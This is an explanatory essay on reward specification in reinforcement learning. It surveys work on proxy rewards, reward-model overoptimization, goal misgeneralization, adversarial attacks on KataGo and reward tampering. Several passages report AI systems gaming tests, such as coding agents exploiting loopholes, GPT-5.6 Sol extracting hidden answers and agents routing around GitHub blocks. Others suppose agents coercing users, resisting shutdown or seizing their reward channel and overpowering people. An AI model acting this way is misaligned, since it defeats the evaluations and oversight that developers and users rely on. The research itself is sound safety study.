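In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton make a distinction much like Cannell's. They write that earlier RL programs did not move from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems with many "seemingly ill-defined rewards". They think agents can now do so by learning from what happens in the world.

Silver and Sutton contrast this with the usual practice of having people judge an agent's output before seeing its effects. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it, while someone else could bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. They call the second kind of reward grounded because it measures a consequence of the agent's action. They argue that an agent trained on experts' advance judgments can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. Their examples of grounded signals include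 heart rate, exam results, profit, energy consumption and atmospheric carbon dioxide levels.

A grounded reward need not be exact. Suppose someone wants to learn Spanish, and the reward is her exam mark. One course would get her 90% but leave her unable to hold a conversation. Another would get her 80% and enable her to talk to her neighbours. The first course earns the higher reward, but she would prefer the second. The mark may accurately record how she did in the exam and still be a proxy for what she wanted.

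Profit can come closer to an exact reward, because some owners do want a business to make as much money as possible. Even they would probably object if the agent committed fraud in their name, or raised this year's profit by ruining the company's reputation. To make profit exact, a designer would have to rule out every such method or account for its harm in the reward.

Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network as the reward function, rather than having designers pick one signal and leave the agent to maximize it. The network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and return a single number. If the user asked to get fitter, the number might depend on her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. She could also report how satisfied she was, and her reports would gradually change how the network selected and combined the signals.

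In a footnote, they add that one could regard the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward, and the mixture of other signals as an inner reward that helps maximize it. Whether the user's feedback was exact would then matter a great deal.

Silver and Sutton don't claim that it would be. They say designers could often correct a bad reward step by step. In their example, an agent is told to make paperclips, and its reward could change in response to people's concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when they notice someone gaming the system. As with people, they write, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

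Byrnes thinks this leaves the main problem unsolved. In his response to the essay, he points out that an agent rewarded for a user's daily steps could attach her fitness tracker to a paint shaker or force her to exercise endlessly. An agent rewarded for her Spanish results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding her satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could force her to say she is satisfied. It could also stop her from switching it off or changing its goals, and step-by-step correction depends on her being able to do both.

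One commenter replied that human feedback would fix the problem in the fitness and Spanish examples. Early in training, the agent would be too weak to coerce anyone, and its first clumsy attempts would get bad feedback. By the time it was strong enough, it would have learned other values, which might be wrong for reasons that had little to do with the reward.

Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learns early in its chess training that losing its queen is usually bad, but can still discover later that a queen sacrifice can win. He expects a capable RL agent that keeps learning to find high-reward strategies it couldn't find at first. He added that people 100,000 years ago had no ice cream or video games, but their descendants invented both, and these appeal strongly to drives that people already had.

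The reply shows that an agent can overturn early lessons, but not that it always will. AlphaZero can try a bad sacrifice in one game and start again in the next. An agent that tries to coerce its user and fails may not get another chance, so the user may be able to stop it before it learns that coercion can earn reward. The commenter also suggested that an agent might learn, without using force, to propose plans that convince people but don't work, because people reward such plans more than an honest admission that it has no solution.

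Another commenter thought that companies might have to solve such problems before they could build very capable agents. An agent that got its reward by writing code that looked good but didn't work would be a poor programmer as well as misaligned. Byrnes answered that the user could hold a reward button and wait. For example, the user could give an agent $100,000, ask it to make $1 billion, and press the button a year after withdrawing the money, once she had checked for anything illegal or underhand. She wouldn't need to understand how the agent had made the money, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

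Byrnes conceded that this would work only until the agent could seize the button. In the terms used here, the button could be close to an exact reward as long as the agent can't reach it and the user's eventual judgment is sound. It becomes a proxy once the agent can seize it. The other commenter accepted much of this, but thought that if a highly capable agent carried out such a task for a year without taking the button, that would be good evidence that alignment was possible. Byrnes agreed for an agent that could take the button and chose not to, but he had been describing one that couldn't take it.

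They also disagreed about how often people can recognize success. The commenter believed that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Byrnes doubted that this was true enough of alignment research, where experts have argued for years without convincing each other, so an agent rewarded for persuading the person with the button might produce arguments that are persuasive but wrong. AlphaProof is evidence for the commenter's view in mathematics, since Lean can quickly check a proof that took days to find. Nobody has a comparable checker for ordinary-language arguments about whether a future AI system will be safe.

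## Failures that come from a proxy reward

Designers have to train on a proxy when nobody can check success directly. The harm this does depends on where the proxy differs from the objective and how hard the agent optimizes the proxy.

### When a pair of rewards is hackable

A strict test for proxies comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a 2022 paper that also circulates with "Gaming" in its title. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

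J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then improves matters by one measure and makes them worse by the other. Ties don't count. If a designer prefers one policy to another and her reward scores them equally, the reward is a proxy in the sense used here, but that pair of policies doesn't make it hackable.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If she rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the reward never ranks one combination above another that she values more. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although she values the latter more.

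Rounding can cause the same problem. If an owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, she can safely set a reward of 1 for each. If she values the kitchen at 3 instead, equal rewards are hackable, because the attic and bedroom together yield more reward than the kitchen (2 versus 1) but are worth less to her (2.5 versus 3).

These verdicts assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room, and consider the owner who values every room at 1 and rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to her and earns no reward. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, is worth 0.5 to her and earns a reward of 0.5. The robot can now earn more reward by doing something she values less, so the reward that passed the test before fails it.

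Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any randomized policy, a proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A trivial proxy gives the agent nothing to learn. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to objectives that a Markov reward can express.

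The reason is geometric. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. The policy's return is

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

so each reward function is a set of fixed weights on these counts. Suppose two of the counts, x and y, can vary independently, the objective is x + y, and the proxy is 2x + y. Raising x by 0.02 and lowering y by 0.03 reduces the objective by 0.01 and increases the proxy by 0.01. One can always find such a change unless the proxy's weights are a positive multiple of the objective's or are all zero.

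An agent with a randomized policy can make these small changes by shifting its action probabilities slightly in any direction, whereas policies without randomness are separate points with nothing in between. For any finite set of policies that don't all have the same counts, Skalse and colleagues show that there is always a non-trivial reward that is unhackable without being equivalent to the objective. They also considered keeping only the policies that score close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Neither restriction makes such a reward possible, because both sets still allow small changes.

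### Hackable but harmless

Here is a case in which the objective and the proxy put three policies in the same order:

| Policy | Objective | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 4 |
| Best | 9 | 9 |
| Best with probability 1/3, otherwise worst | 3 | 3 |

The mixture in the last row scores higher than the middle policy on the objective (3 versus 2) but lower on the proxy (3 versus 4). The same is true of any mixture that chooses the best policy with probability between 2/9 and 4/9. The pair is therefore hackable, but an agent that fully optimizes the proxy will choose the best policy, which the designer also wants. She loses something only if training stops at the wrong moment, as with the clumsy cleaning robot.

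Even AlphaZero's reward is a hackable proxy for the goals of some people who want it to win. Suppose a tournament gives three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. A program that wins 40% of its games and loses the rest averages 1.2 points, while a program that always draws averages 1. Under AlphaZero's reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the first program averages −0.2 and the second 0, so their order is reversed. But a program that can win every game does best under both systems.

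If the proxy and the objective never differ by more than D in the return they give any policy, the policy with the highest proxy return falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2D. This is because the proxy return can be at most D too high for the chosen policy and at most D too low for the best one. If the two rewards differ by at most 0.001 at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, D is 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1. The shortfall is then at most 0.2, in a task where a reward of 1 at every step would return 100. Such a proxy is almost certainly hackable, but almost nobody would mind a loss this small.

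Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that their definition counts a reward as hackable whether a change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, or does the reverse. A dishwashing robot's reward is therefore hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, though training is unlikely to find that policy. Even so, they conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". This conclusion goes further than their theorem, which doesn't measure how much true reward would be lost.

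In work cited by Skalse and colleagues, Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote proxy rewards by hand for a range of environments and trained agents on them. Reward hacking occurred in five of the nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, both the proxy and the true reward rose for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed, so early improvement is weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

### Optimizing a learned reward too far

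A learned reward does little harm if all its errors are small, but their sizes usually vary widely. Chatbot developers often use a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The model may be accurate for ordinary answers but badly wrong about strange ones, and an agent that searches for high scores will find some answers that the model scores too highly.

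In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the objective. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either with RL or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

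To measure how far optimization had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the original did and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in the objective closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
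- d(α − β log d) for RL

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling gives its largest gain, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among more worsens the result as measured by the objective, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

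Noise in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the objective plus independent noise, and the objective and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score 4 above average on the proxy are then, on average, 2 above average on the objective, and answers that score 6 above are 3 above. The objective rises only half as much as the proxy on average, but more optimization still helps. Since the objective fell, the errors must have had some other pattern. For example, they may have been largest for unusual answers.

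Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the labels barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also subtracted a KL divergence penalty from the reward, a common precaution. In their runs, this worked like stopping training early and did not improve the objective score at a given divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

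Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model, but over-optimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula above also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the objective. A set of preferences can therefore be a proxy even if nobody turns it into an explicit reward function.

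Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain can be at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. While K is the smaller of the two quantities, more optimization can help. Once K passes the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 41%.

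In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the best objective score fit the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), but it fit log M itself almost as well, with an R² of 0.990. Only the two larger proxies, with noiseless labels, gave significant evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues reranked or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and they haven't yet tested the rule on human preferences or on a policy they trained.

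### What a very capable agent could do with a proxy

An over-optimized chatbot gives worse answers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider what might happen if the agent could reshape its surroundings. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they prove a result that rests on these assumptions:

- The reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
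- The agent then knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one reveals nothing about the others. They are also independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

The researchers define catastrophe by comparison with two agents. One knows nothing about the environment or the objective, like an untrained robot that falls over. It is useless but does little damage. The other is extremely capable and pursues a reward unrelated to what people want, so it may change the world beyond recognition. The researchers assume that the second agent's result is far worse, and they call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two agents' results.

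Their theorem gives the least information about the true objective that the proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the result of pursuing an unrelated reward. More precisely, D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one that lands heads with probability v, which is the second agent's average result plus half its standard deviation.

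The designer has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can attain at least one of them. If the threshold is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits (half a megabyte) of information about the objective.

That is not much by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But with a threshold of 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if v is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The theorem shows what would follow if p or v were extreme, but it doesn't establish that they are, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

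The independence assumption matters even more. There are far too many possible chess games to list, yet the rules identify every won game in a few lines, because the values of different games follow a common pattern. The researchers acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes whose members all have the same value. The quantity p then becomes the chance that the agent can reach the most attainable group. They argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If a capable agent could nearly always reach some broad group, such as "the power grid keeps running much as it does now", p would be close to 1 and the huge multiplier would disappear.

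So the theorem supports Cannell's practical worry when the objective has very little structure that a designer could describe or an agent could learn. How closely human preferences fit that description is still an open question.

The researchers' example shows how a competent agent could make an ordinary proxy dangerous. A utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Both measures look excellent, but the risk of a disastrous blackout has increased.

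Once the company noticed, it could forbid both tricks. The researchers accept that a designer can usually fix a fault she has found, but doubt that she could list every fault in advance. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions a small case of this kind. When developers at Qwen blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

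*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also contains a more hopeful theorem. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of a proxy and a limit on optimization lets the agent do better than one that knows nothing, provided that some of the uninformed policies are better than others. This fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The main theorem concerns a reward that the designer fixes once, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps learning from her what she wants.

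### Reward hacking in language models

Language models already learn to exploit faulty rewards when training allows it. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming problems for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They deliberately left three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. A model earned 4 points for passing and 1 for setting out its reasoning in the right format.

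In some runs, the prompt described the tricks and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most of the training settings. This is a clear example of a proxy, since the reward reinforced behaviour that the instructions ruled out.

In other runs, the prompt didn't mention the tricks, but the researchers had first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. With the same faulty reward, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. A program can't learn to exploit a loophole that it never tries, so the same proxy can lead one program to cheat but not another.

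To find out whether cheating in training leads to wider misbehaviour, the researchers tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic result in which models learned to hack the company's real coding environments and then behaved badly in unrelated tests. With open models, the effect was inconsistent. Among the models that learned to cheat after reading the documents, the average rate of misaligned answers ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. One run reached 65% on a test called Frame Colleague, but the same model also drifted somewhat towards misalignment when the researchers trained it with the loopholes closed. In a set of runs that accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the overall rate for the largest GPT-OSS model fell.

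*Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports a stronger effect in a separate experiment. A model trained to hack rewards joined in unauthorized cyberattacks in every simulated incident tested, while the version without that training never did.

Cheating also interferes with measurement. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

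| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Based on other benchmark results, METR believes the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, so the largest figure probably reflects loopholes in the tests more than skill.

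Like Palisade's chess study, this test used a finished model, so it doesn't show which rewards, if any, taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But if a developer used the raw scores as a reward, the cheating solutions METR caught would receive the same reward as honest ones, and on some long tasks they might be much easier to find.

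Giving no credit for detected cheating would improve such a reward but not make it exact, because undetected cheating would still earn more than an honest failure. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. But METR is concerned about future models, because if they appear to misbehave much less, an ordinary evaluation before release can't show whether they are better behaved or better at hiding it.

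## Failures that occur under an exact reward

Even when the reward exactly matches what the designer wants, the system can still fail in ways that a more careful specification would not prevent. It may have learned a different goal that earned just as much reward in training. It may have learned the right goal but make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. If it has access to the channel that delivers its reward, it may also have an incentive to take control of it.

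### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

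If the designer wants the character to get the coin, this reward is exact in both sets of levels. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly chosen reward by the agent's low score. An agent with a faulty reward scores highly while doing something unwanted, as the boat circling in its lagoon did, but an agent that misgeneralizes scores poorly on the same reward that trained it.

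The agent does sometimes get the coin, because the coin often lies in its path. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, their agent reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right reached it in 55.50%. The researchers were promoting their own proprietary method, which raised the agent's figure to 71.70% after further practice in the new levels, so the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of them. In their proposed set-up, a person would first choose which of two candidate goals was the intended one.

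In the training levels, getting the coin and running to the right require the same moves and earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls training ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best for both in every training situation, and proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective in other situations. Whether it does depends on factors such as which goal is easier for the network to learn.

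The rule that awards the 10 points is correct in every level, but the designer had no training levels in which running right fails to earn them. A policy that runs right and one that gets the coin therefore earn the same return in training, although the designer prefers the second. One could call the reward inexact for this reason, but it is clearer to judge a reward function over all the situations she cares about and to treat the choice of training levels as a separate matter.

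Langosco and colleagues found that varying the training levels helped a lot, even when they moved the coin in just 2% of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to find useful levels automatically, by training on those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A level with the coin in the middle is a good candidate, because an agent that runs past the coin misses the whole reward. But the designer's level generator must be able to produce such a level.

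The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that features of training other than the coin's fixed position can also cause failures. In one game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

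### A wrong goal or no goal

An agent can also do badly in a new situation because it can no longer act competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from competent pursuit of the wrong goal, using an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner often showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of competence. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Its past reward was part of its input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

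Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two main requirements. First, in the new situation, the system must still have the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra training or prompting would bring those abilities out. Second, the system's behaviour must fit some other goal, which it achieves well. The system doesn't have to represent that goal internally or want anything.

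The problem doesn't have to come from reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions with two unknowns. In each, the model first asks the user for the missing values. When they then gave Gopher 6 + 2 to evaluate, it replied, "What's 6?" They acknowledge that they built many of the paper's examples to fail, so these don't show how common the problem is.

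Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) produced the same failure in language models with RL in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made A the right answer. They rewarded models for choosing the right option and for using the required format. The answer key was correct for every training question, but a model could earn full marks by choosing A every time.

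When tested on 135 new questions with the options shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, hardly better than guessing. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67%. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy, so the same training data can cause this failure in one model and not another.

Some models still worked out the correct number but then chose A. This happened in about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers according to a language model judge, and in 19% according to a simpler check of the final number in the working. The two measures differ too much for either figure to be precise, but both figures were far higher than those for the model trained on shuffled options.

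The preference for A also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a question with one harmful option and one honest one. The Qwen2.5-1.5B model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was A and in none when it was B. Although this was only one question, the swap shows that the model was responding to the option's position rather than its content. After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, some models recovered almost completely, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on roughly 84% of a small set of general-knowledge questions.

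No developer would knowingly put every right answer in the same place, but real training data could contain subtler patterns of this kind. A developer could not tell from a high training score whether a model had learned the task or the pattern.

The goals that agents learn in this way can be quite orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. Assigning each object a single score for each agent was enough to predict which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on one object and then another kept preferences from the first stage. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Colour mattered more in a similar maze test by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow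 line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which feature an agent will follow.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The Go program KataGo has the right goal and still fails. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but not by playing Go well.

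An early version of the attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon. It relied on the way Tromp-Taylor rules count dead stones, and some Go players dismissed it as a technicality. The later attack doesn't depend on the scoring rules. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo estimates that it is very likely to win until shortly before it loses the whole ring. Human experts have learned to use this attack to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

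KataGo blunders because it misjudges the position. A flawed reward doesn't explain the blunder, since KataGo's training counts both the result and the score, and losing a huge group is bad for both. Nor does a wrong goal, because nobody has identified anything that KataGo achieves by letting its stones die, whereas the CoinRun agent was good at getting to the end of the level. More search made the attack less effective, as one would expect if KataGo had the right goal but a wrong forecast. Better planning would probably just get the CoinRun agent to the end of the level sooner.

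Extra training on such positions helped KataGo resist the original attack, so by Shah and colleagues' provisional test it may already have had the necessary ability. Its failure still isn't goal misgeneralization, because its behaviour doesn't fit another goal.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with other versions of the ring. As of that study, nobody had found a reliable defence.

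Langosco and colleagues think that a wrong goal could be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent causes only accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. But the Go results show that an opponent can make accidents frequent. KataGo seldom loses a ring in ordinary play, yet an opponent who knows the weakness can make it lose one in almost every game.

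### The truthful box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent learns from experience what brings reward and plans far ahead to get as much of it as possible.

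The argument has six premises, which in plain terms are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings. It will therefore consider that its reward might depend on the number on the box, or on the number the camera sees.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis.
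4. It can test them cheaply, for example by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough ways to act can probably do it. This includes securing the camera against interference for a very long time.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably defeat people who tried to stop it.

The first four premises lead to the test with the card. Before the test, the camera has always shown the number on the box, so the agent's data fit both hypotheses equally well. The card produces a reward of 1, which confirms the camera hypothesis, and the agent then plans to keep a 1 in front of the camera. The last two premises imply that this plan leads to catastrophe, because the agent could always make its control of the camera a little more secure by using more of the energy and resources that people also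 need. Cohen used the argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 35%.

As in CoinRun, the training data fit two goals. But the CoinRun agent was wrong about what earned the reward, while this agent correctly learns that its reward is whatever the camera sees. By the strict definition used here, the reward it receives is exact until it can interfere with the camera, and then becomes a proxy, like a chess result that the player can edit. The number on the box is still an exact measure of what the designer wants, so she can't fix the problem by describing her wishes better.

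The fourth premise is weaker if people are watching. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, a million steps remain, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can gain 0.4 on every later step, so the expected gain from the test is about 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 40,000. If people notice the card and switch the agent off, it loses about 600,000. A 1% risk of this reduces its expected reward by 6,000, so the test is still worthwhile, but a 10% risk reduces it by 60,000, so the test isn't. The agent might wait until the risk was lower, though, so oversight helps only as long as people can maintain it.

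A designer could also try to make the third premise false. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that works in a closed room for one episode at a time and prefers models of the world that use little memory. A model in which its reward depends on events outside the room should need more memory, so the agent is meant to reject such models and have no reason to interfere outside. It might still be able to fool a camera inside the room. Cohen and colleagues discuss other remedies, such as making the agent care only about the near future or having it imitate people, and raise concerns about each.

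Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, study when an agent would have a reason to interfere with its reward. In one approach, the agent judges its predicted future by its current reward function instead of by the rewards it expects to receive. It then gains nothing by rewriting the function, because the current function doesn't reward doing so. The agent could still feed the function false information, so preventing that requires a separate safeguard.

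Another objection concerns the agent's motives. A monk may suspect that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it might change what he cares about. A defender of the argument could reply that an agent's deeper motives make no difference if it uses reward to work out what counts as success and then pursues success. That is a good reply for such an agent, but it assumes that training would produce one.

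### Does the trained system want reward?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputed that assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever habits of thought and action led to it, which doesn't necessarily make reward the system's goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts away rubbish. Training strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and finding a bin. The robot may later learn that the button changes its habits without wanting to press it. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, because pressing it could train the robot to stop tidying.

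Training favours systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that it equally favours anything that always goes along with reward. For example, if the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training rewards an agent for reaching red things as much as for seeking reward.

The CoinRun results support him on this. The agent's network included a critic that learned to predict future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right, past the place the critic valued most, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The agent's policy was therefore directed neither at the coin nor at the reward the critic predicted.

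Turner's argument is weaker if the agent finds the button while it is still exploring, because the reward would then strengthen the habit of pressing it. He recommended keeping the button out of reach until the agent could foresee the effects of pressing it. A language model may not need to find the button by exploring, because it has already read about rewards and how to exploit them. Turner later wrote that in 2022 he had not understood that this reading could lead a model to think about reward early in RL, when training might reinforce those thoughts. The open models that learned to cheat on programming tests after reading about the loopholes are a related case, though exploiting faulty tests doesn't show that a model wants reward for its own sake.

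In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. These adjust the policy directly, without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. The agent in the box argument does plan ahead, so with this limit the essay doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues. It is an open question which of these two kinds of system advanced AI will resemble more.

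The writer Gwern Branwen argued that AlphaZero does aim at its reward. With enough time, its search would reach the end of every line of play, where the rules determine the true result, and any errors in the network's estimates would disappear. He regarded the network as a store of earlier search results that saves time. He mocked the idea of setting AlphaZero aside as an annoying exception, as if advanced systems would never plan, reason or search.

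Turner denied that AlphaZero was an exception. Its search relies mostly on the network's learned estimates rather than the reward itself, so he thought the whole system might be optimizing for something that had correlated with reward in training, "like winning or capturing pieces".

Most lines in a search of 800 simulations stop well before the end of the game, so Turner is right that the search relies heavily on learned estimates. KataGo's losses of ring-shaped groups show how wrong such estimates can be, and that a practical amount of search doesn't always correct them. But Gwern is right about capturing pieces, because more search makes the program more likely to give up a piece when that improves its chances of winning, which would be odd if it were optimizing for captures.

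Turner's other suggestion, winning, is hard to distinguish from reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. AlphaZero never faces that choice, because none of its moves can earn a reward of 1 without winning the game.

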